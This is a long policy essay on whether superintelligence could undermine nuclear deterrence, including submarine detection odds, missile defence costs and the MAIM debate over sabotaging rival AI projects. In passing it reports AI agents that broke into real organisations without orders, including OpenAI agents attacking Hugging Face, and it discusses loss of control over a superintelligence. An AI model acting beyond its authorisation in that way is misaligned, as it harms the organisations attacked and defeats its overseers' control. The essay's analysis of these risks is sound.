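The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026; Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might affect four recurring contests in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It advises the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide for themselves how to carry out an order. These uses fall well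 short of a decisive weapon, and two of them, deception and cyber resilience, would also help a weaker state survive a stronger one.

One of the RAND calculations shows why production matters. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle between 300 superb autonomous jets, each able to destroy nine opponents for every loss, and 950 cheaper drones. The drones win. The numbers fit a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out around the time of the First World War:

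fighting strength = quality × number²

Lanchester's square law scores a force by multiplying the quality of its weapons by the square of their number. If 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, fight 950 drones, the jets score 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones score 902,500 (1 × 950²). A ninefold advantage in quality is offset by a threefold advantage in numbers, so 900 drones would be enough for a draw. The formula assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, which is rarely true in a real battle, but it does show why a much better design can still lose if factories have made too few copies. A superintelligence that could run the factories as well as design the weapons might give a state both quality and numbers. This is speculative, because nobody has seen AI speed up arms production on the scale required.

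### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest part

Even a state that got this far would face a rival able to destroy its cities. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's army before it could threaten the population with destruction, so the stronger side usually won. Fearon compares those wars to wrestling matches, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such an auction, the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

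Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end nuclear deterrence. They discussed their argument again in a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026). An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut off the leaders who order their use, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. It would probably have to combine these methods within minutes or hours.

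### Eight submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that can sometimes pick up a wake on the surface. Underwater drones might then follow a submarine after other sensors had found it.

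Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that tracking missile submarines with drones was plausible but extremely difficult. Current drones cannot operate for long, and they cannot communicate far without revealing their presence. The defender can also use countermeasures, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited work by Thomas Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

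A state can still gain a temporary advantage in finding submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. Even then, the Americans could not have counted on destroying all of them at once.

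Finding most of the submarines is not enough, as an illustrative calculation makes clear. Suppose that a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and that an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The probability of destroying all eight is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

At least one submarine therefore survives in about a third of such attacks, and Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all eight, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9987 against each, or roughly one failure in 800. If the country also had 50 missile trucks, and the attacker could destroy each with a probability of 0.99, the chance of destroying all the trucks and, at the original odds, all the submarines would fall to about 40 per cent.

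However, the submarines' fates might not be independent. Boats of the same design make similar noises and leave similar wakes, so a breakthrough that finds one would probably find the others, and a countermeasure that hides one would probably hide the others. In the extreme case, there is a 95 per cent chance that the new method works against the whole fleet and a 5 per cent chance that it works against none of it. Each submarine is in as much danger as before, but the chance that at least one escapes falls to 5 per cent.

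| Result of the attack | Independent odds for each submarine | One method that works on all or none |
|---|---|---|
| All eight destroyed | 66% | 95% |
| Between one and seven survive | 34% | 0% |
| All eight survive | About 1 in 26 billion | 5% |

The breakthrough raises the chance of complete success from 66 to 95 per cent without improving the odds against any single submarine. But because it relies on a shared method, an attacker who failed would face all eight submarines, rather than the one that would most likely survive if the odds were independent. The attacker could not rehearse against the whole fleet to find out which result to expect.

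SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 navies would have sensing methods that nobody had expected before the end of the century, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would be obsolete before its first deployment. The factor of ten is an assumption, so the scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it is a reasonable warning against relying too heavily on one submarine design that has to stay hidden for decades.

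Pimpale proposes a more specific system, with a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes and other satellites using lasers to find hulls down to about 200 metres. The radar needs a moving submarine and the right conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and neither can follow a submarine continuously, so he adds a fleet of underwater drones. These methods might fail for different reasons on different days, which would make the attacker's odds closer to independent again. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, America, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

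### Missile trucks

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which AI has a better chance of finding. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and China displays many of its launchers in parades, so programmers have pictures to train software on.

In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck could be, so it does not need to know the truck's exact location. A truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour, and that a satellite last detected ten minutes ago, could be anywhere within a 10-kilometre radius, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If better software cut the delay to two minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres. This is one twenty-fifth of the original area, because the area depends on the square of the delay, and the attacker would need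 far fewer warheads to cover it.

The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, or driving the real ones faster and under cloud cover. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though this would be much more provocative. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani accepts that the attacker would improve its methods too, and that the resulting contest could make both sides less secure.

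Edward Geist of RAND doubts that even a superintelligence could solve the problem. An attacker has to merge readings from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture of where everything is, which Geist argues can be computationally intractable, meaning that it would take more calculation than any possible computer could do. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist's argument about deception is easier to accept. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could become a "fog of war machine", which would help the hider at least as much as the finder.

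### Missile defence and its price

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike by stopping the few missiles that survived. The defending system would have less than 30 minutes to find missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help predict a missile's path or recognise a decoy, but it would need good data on the decoys, and rivals could deliberately make their missile tests misleading.

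Pimpale thinks that cost is the main obstacle to missile defence, and that AI could remove it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country that relies on missile defence goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. He presents these as round numbers, but they imply a hundredfold cut, while his own forecast is that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and a rival could still add cheap decoys.

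The tenfold saving is also hard to derive from his evidence. He looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration takes 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to eliminate most of the cost of making and launching the rockets. Pimpale's partial answer is that buyers of components also pay for design and testing. For this reason, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings could add up, but he has not shown that they would cut costs tenfold.

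Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean, and a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon observes that governments have failed to stop drug smugglers despite great efforts.

### Orders to fire

An attack on nuclear command would aim to stop leaders from receiving a warning or sending an order. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some command bunkers around the world are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them. AI would not help an attacker much in destroying bunkers that deep, but it might help the attacker break into the command system's computers.

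Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten a state's ability to retaliate, and also the most uncertain. AISI's results give some support to its plausibility, since they show AI improving quickly at breaking into networks. Fearon's main answer is to air-gap nuclear systems, separating them much more rigorously from other networks. That would help but would not guarantee their safety. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that were not connected to the internet.

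Even a successful intrusion would probably disable a command system only for a while, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered. Testing the malware on the real networks first would risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to start retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

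### Would anyone use it?

How reliable a first strike has to be is partly a political question. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The American government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could change the balance of power well before it made a perfect strike possible, because American threats would become more believable.

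Leaders might still refuse to take the risk. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. America also had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it did not use them to impose its will on Moscow. The early American arsenal was small and the Red Army was very large, so the comparison is limited, but it is the closest historical case of one country having a decisive weapon to itself.

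Seeking a decisive advantage could also be dangerous. According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and if it does not, other countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, endangering everyone, including the winner. Those countries might spread out their launchers, let junior officers decide when to fire, or attack the AI project itself, as the proponents of MAIM expect.

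Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do if a superintelligence could secretly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. He objects to crediting superintelligence with every power that physics allows, because analysts could then imagine an endless series of threats with no possible defence. This is a fair reason not to justify a policy by assuming such powers, but it is not evidence that they are impossible.

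### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Nearly all of these countermeasures take time, so the leader's advantage depends heavily on how quickly it could turn superintelligence into working forces. Historians of technology and war have mostly found that inventing a technology first matters less than using it well. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 Germany used tanks far better than Britain or France, despite having fewer. Mitre made the same general point to the Senate, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book on how military innovations spread.

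Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, developed the argument for whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in many industries. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and mechanical skills through American industries. By analogy, the country with the most engineers, companies and officials able to use AI would gain the most from it, even if a rival had built the best model.

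Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied this reasoning to the AGI race in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, warning that a fixation on superintelligence could make America lose the competition to adopt AI. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that he worried American companies would make the breakthroughs while the government struggled with old bureaucracy and budget rules, and that China might get there later but put the technology to use faster. Paul Scharre, who also studies military technology, described an "adoption competition" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez and pointed out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

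Many practical problems can delay deployment. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning a prototype into a system that people trust in operations. A system needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who is responsible, and it has to work with equipment that wasn't designed for it. It would also have to work after an enemy had cut troops' internet connection. If all this takes years, a lead of a few months in the underlying model would give a state very little advantage on the battlefield.

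However, superintelligence might speed up its own adoption. People had to work out how to redesign factories for electricity and army tactics for tanks, whereas a superintelligence could itself write the software to connect old equipment, plan the factories and teach the troops. Pimpale gives a small but good example. Defence contractors have to find engineers with security clearances, which makes their labour expensive, but a government would have to clear an AI only once and could then run as many copies as it liked.

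This weakens the historical argument, because none of Ding's or Horowitz's cases involves a technology that could organise its own introduction. But it does not defeat the argument entirely. Fearon points out that a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and keep information to themselves, and a more intelligent adviser would not make them agree. A government could let the AI make those decisions, but it would be trusting the system with its armed forces before anyone had much experience of it. Tests and exercises also take time, especially for an attack in which one mistake could lead to nuclear retaliation.

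The available evidence concerns much weaker systems and is mixed. GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon very quickly, but most of its users only had to open a chatbot. At Anthropic, the models' rate of improvement rose far less than staff thought their own productivity had. If even an AI company loses much of the benefit of using AI, an army should probably expect to lose more.

For Winter-Levy, the question is whether the leader can turn better AI into better weapons faster than its rivals can respond. If it can, even for a year or two, their nuclear forces could become vulnerable during that time. Rivals would have some warning if the leader had to launch thousands of interceptors or fill the ocean with sensors, because satellites and ships would detect the work. They might have none if the leader just became much better at analysing the pictures its satellites were already taking. A sudden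 improvement in analysis would threaten truck-mounted missiles first, so China and Russia would have more reason to worry than Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

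## Would rivals attack a superintelligence project to stop it?

A government that expected a rival's AI to expose its nuclear missiles could attack the AI project before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

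"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. A country that built superintelligence and kept control of it might dominate all others, while a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. The paper argues that rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would sabotage the project before its completion, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to begin. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower attacked because the other could still destroy it in return.

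Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyber attack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
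| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might mistake the effects of sabotage for bad luck. They also doubt that anyone could protect such a project. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a threat.

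To keep the stand-off stable, governments would have to tell each other what they would do and when, so that nobody mistook a cyber attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, whom threats might not deter. States should place data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Inspectors, possibly AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules, could help rivals avoid attacking data centres that ran only ordinary chatbots.

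Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, without any treaty. Their case that the means of sabotage exist is reasonable, since data centres are conspicuous and intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign computers. They write that deterrence requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but their chapter on it cites no government that has announced such a policy. The vulnerability of AI projects has therefore been assessed, but it remains speculative that states would exploit it in time and that their rivals would hold back as a result.

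### When would an attack be worthwhile?

A simple model, which is only illustrative, helps to separate the disagreements. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would give it dominance, and L the loss to the threatened state if it did. An attack costs c, including any retaliation, and has a chance s of stopping the project. A state that waits has an expected loss of p × L. A state that attacks pays c for certain and still suffers the loss if the attack fails, so its expected loss is c + (1 − s) × p × L. Attacking is the cheaper choice when:

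s × p × L > c

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the threshold, p > c / (s × L). If s is 0.4, L is 100 and c is 10, the state attacks once it puts the chance of dominance above 0.25. Doubling s to 0.8 halves the threshold to 0.125. Better methods of sabotage therefore make a state willing to attack on weaker suspicions.

The model also shows why a rival might start low on the escalation ladder. Suppose that L is still 100, covert sabotage has a 0.2 chance of working and costs 2, and a missile strike has a 0.8 chance and costs 40. Sabotage beats waiting once p passes 0.1, and a strike beats waiting once p passes 0.5, but sabotage remains better than a strike until p reaches about 0.63. If the risk of nuclear war raised the cost of a strike to 100, a strike would never beat waiting, because p would have to exceed 1.25.

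Nobody has measured any of the four inputs. No state is publicly known to have tried to stop a superintelligence project, so there is no success rate from which to estimate s. The value of p depends on when superintelligence will arrive, which forecasters disagree about by decades, and on whether it would overcome nuclear deterrence. L depends on what the winner would do with its power, and c on how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an unprecedented attack. The numbers above were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The model is useful for identifying which input each objection to MAIM concerns.

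### Could a rival see the threshold coming?

To decide when to act, a government has to estimate p from outside the project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government could miss an advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 projects are about to produce a superintelligence, and spies raise the alarm about 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. That would produce 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of alarms would be real. A state with the model's threshold of 0.25 would still attack after every alarm, and about 70 per cent of its attacks would be on harmless projects.

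The events of 2026 suggest that the real problem is at least this hard. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not establish whether the company's faster progress would last. A foreign spy might see documents that METR did not, but could not ask the staff to explain them. OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose more transparency, backed by inspections. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has to act on what it thinks it sees, so its misreadings will do more harm than those of a government that only watches.

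A rival might also know all about a project and still not be alarmed. Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis have questioned whether governments would have the foresight to consider drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to investigate a rival's technology, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. Their reply establishes that China would investigate, but not that it would be alarmed enough to consider drastic action. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also expects close Chinese monitoring, but notes that influential people in China are more inclined than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

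If those doubts persisted, Beijing's estimate of p would stay low even if the American project were about to succeed. Beijing would then have no reason to attack, so there would be no threat to deter Washington. IAPS points out that whether China believes an American superintelligence would disempower it is a separate question from whether it really would.

### Would sabotage work?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a reply published soon after the original paper, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) found the threat of attack hard to believe. Mazarr restated their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects future systems to depend less on single powerful chips and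 more on large networks of linked ones, which would presumably give an attacker more to destroy.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a leading AI project is still an unusually good target. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories protect their information badly, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. The owners could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down.

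The attacker would probably not need to find every data centre, an advantage that neither side discusses at length. A country that destroys seven of eight missile submarines may still lose its cities to the eighth, but a project that lost nine of ten equal data centres would have only a tenth of its computing power left and would probably fall behind. However, the project's software would survive if its engineers had stored copies elsewhere, and so would their knowledge. Most attacks would therefore only delay the project. If a successful attack only halved the chance of dominance, the threshold in the model would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

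Of the ways a rival might try to stop a superintelligence project, cyber attacks have the most relevant measurements. AISI's tests of recent models suggest that breaking in will get easier. But defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and the company closest to superintelligence would presumably have the best model. It is therefore unclear whether cyber attacks are becoming more or less likely to succeed.

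Even if sabotage worked, the threat of it might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues point out that giving up a project leaves a state roughly where a successful attack would. If rivals had a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, the state would have a 40 per cent chance of finishing it if it carried on and no chance if it gave up. Abecassis makes a similar objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods if its rivals threatened to attack the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. The RAND objection also depends on the assumption that failing is little worse than giving up. A government that had already spent several hundred billion dollars on underground data centres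 would lose that money as well if it failed. But leaders who expected to dominate the world might think even that loss worth risking.

### Where is the red line?

Rehman and his colleagues also objected that there was no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did propose one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the owner would get a decade of AI development in a year.

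Abecassis examined this line in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on what MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, but the paper gives only its author's opinion. Abecassis begins with a 2023 article in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed an international moratorium on advanced AI and said its members should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Both Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM assume that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a machine smarter than people.

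Abecassis thinks a recursion might come too late to serve as that level, because it could produce a superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. They add that if a recursion did prove too late, inspections would let states agree on earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. This concession is sensible, but it makes MAIM more like the treaty Yudkowsky wanted and less like a situation that already exists.

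The line between partial and full autonomy is also blurred. A company could let AI do nearly all its research while an employee clicked a button to approve each experiment, and a rival would have to decide whether that counted as full autonomy.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and adversaries seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. But these comparisons are less reassuring than they look. A recursion would be harder to notice than a power grid failure because it would take place inside a company's computers. A court can hear both sides after the event, but a state applying MAIM would have to decide beforehand, in secret, and largely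 on its own evidence.

### Would the threats start a war?

The RAND critics' most serious objection was that MAIM would make rivals watch each other with near paranoia and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They called threats to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself. They concede that most people do not yet regard building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as officials understand the stakes. They also expect rational states to escalate anyway if nobody arranges cooperation, and say that MAIM's warnings and inspections would make the process more orderly.

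The last point is the strongest, but it doesn't settle whether a race with a declared policy of sabotage would be more dangerous than a race without one. Critics and supporters of the policy both need to answer that question to make their case. A clear warning might stop a government from blundering into a conflict, but it might also oblige the government that gave it to attack, because doing nothing would make its other threats less believable.

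Under MAD, a state can wait, because it can retaliate after it sees a nuclear attack. MAIM works only if somebody acts before the project succeeds, so uncertainty gives states a reason to act sooner. Wildeford argues, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in joint criticisms with Delaney, that the comparison fails partly because retaliation would be unreliable and nobody might know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, since an anonymous attack can still stop a project.

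The problem with this reply is that, although a saboteur who passes off an attack as a software fault risks little, the victim learns nothing about the saboteur's resolve. The victim might just restart the training run, or might blame the wrong country. In 2026, American AI agents broke into real organisations without orders. If similar agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could take it for sabotage, though the new US-China incident channel might reduce such confusion.

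The historical precedents are not encouraging either. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and the original paper notes that Washington considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and China had none until 1964. America and China could both answer an attack today with nuclear weapons, so c would be far higher. The American government also decided against attacking China, even though it had much less to fear then.

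### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), studied preventive war as a whole, in which a state attacks to avoid a worse position later. They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and set aside whether it is technically possible. They listed the variables that would push leaders towards war and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

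*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, has the same finding. This is a problem for MAIM, because its supporters worry mainly about a follower attacking the leader, while Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to attack the follower. In the illustrative model, one possible reason is that a state that already had AGI might be better at sabotage and better protected against retaliation. If s rose to 0.8 and c fell to 5, that state would attack a rival project that had only a 6.25 per cent chance of gaining dominance.

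These are political judgements, and there have been no AGI crises to check them against. They are still better supported than the claim that sabotage is the default, because the researchers compared several routes to war instead of assuming that a state with a motive would act. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage, while American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. So neither government seems to hold the beliefs that would make an attack attractive.

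The newsletter Import AI found a dilemma in the RAND study. If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, then people who explain its potential to them may make the world more dangerous. But keeping leaders ignorant would not be much safer, because they would probably learn about it eventually, perhaps from an intelligence report in the middle of a crisis, when they would have less time to think.

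### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is RAND's most direct alternative to MAIM. Karl Mueller was also one of the three critics. He and David Frelinger want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and to develop ways of countering whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

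Both sides appeal to the Cold War but draw opposite lessons. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a data centre rather like a Cold War city, which had to stay vulnerable so that its government would show restraint. Frelinger and Mueller treat the AI industry more like a missile submarine, whose ability to survive an attack removed the temptation to strike first. Mazarr shares this view and argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because Cold War stability came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike.

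In the model, resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack works. If s were 0.1, with L at 100 and c at 10, the threshold would be 1, and only a certain danger could justify an attack. Measures against a rival's new weapons would lower L. If L fell to 20 and s stayed at 0.4, the threshold would be 1.25, which no project could reach.

But the two effects apply to different countries. A more resilient American industry would make Chinese sabotage less likely to work, and American countermeasures would make Washington less afraid of a Chinese breakthrough. Neither would reduce what China could lose if America gained dominance, and countermeasures that included very good missile defences would increase it. A rival that expected these protections to make sabotage impossible would also have a reason to try it before they were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that states might see such fortification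 as a drastic escalation. The Rideout Strategy would therefore work best if China adopted something similar at about the same time.

Mazarr's own version, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", tries to deal with this by adding reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also collect better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and computer networks. Mazarr admits that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

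Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one country absolute power. This is plausible for military hardware, which takes years to build and test, but less certain for software. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress, which makes a long, gradual transition somewhat harder to assume, though a doubling is not a sudden threshold. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could bring back the fear of strategic defeat.

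Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience and risk management central to competition over AI, with or without superintelligence. Some of his proposals would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would also help against ordinary criminals, whereas a policy of sabotaging foreign AI projects would have no comparable use without superintelligence.

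### Would it be safer to go faster?

Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence is one of five papers in a collection from Perry World House and RAND. In another, Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three kinds: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and offering the attacker something better. He thinks punishment would be particularly difficult after covert sabotage or an assassination, because the victim might not know who was responsible. Like Mitre, he warns that a false belief about AGI could start a war.

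According to the introduction to Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI in which governments do not know what their rivals have. In her view, a faster and more open race might therefore be safer, because everyone would share an understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is the problem, because companies already neglect safety and security to keep up, and the consequences will get worse as their systems improve.

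They disagree about whether shortening the period of danger is worth a higher risk each year. If each year of uncertainty carried a 5 per cent risk of a mistaken attack, the total risk would be about 40 per cent over ten years but only 14 per cent over three, which supports Kreps. But if the faster race raised the annual risk to 15 per cent, the total over three years would be about 39 per cent, and almost all the benefit would disappear. Nobody knows the real annual risk in either case. Kreps's proposal also requires openness, which is hard to expect from governments and companies that are racing each other.

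Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that a conventional treaty could help. Inspectors can tell a uranium plant from other factories, but military and civilian AI may use the same model on the same chips. To verify a treaty, inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn each country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to recognise, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join for access to government contracts and to avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

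Such a cartel could help with drones and command software. It would help less with a superintelligence, because China would feel little safer if a system that threatened its missiles were labelled civilian.

### Does racing harm the racer?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself. They start from the assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence, which are that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. They argue that, on these same assumptions, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy.

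*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents these dangers as successive barriers. America would have to finish its project without provoking an attack, then keep control of a machine built in a hurry. Finally, it would have to stop the machine's owners from overruling Congress and the courts, since a system stronger than every foreign army would also be stronger than any domestic institution. If the country had a 70 per cent chance of passing each barrier, its chance of passing all three would be only about 34 per cent.

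This is a good argument against racing for world domination, and the US-China commission's proposed Manhattan Project would have been close to that. It is a much weaker argument against people who want America to lead for other reasons. If they expect AI to help the economy and the armed forces but never to make nuclear deterrence obsolete, they reject the first assumption and have much less reason to fear an attack. Many American officials seem to hold something like this view, although speeches about "winning" AI make it hard to be sure.

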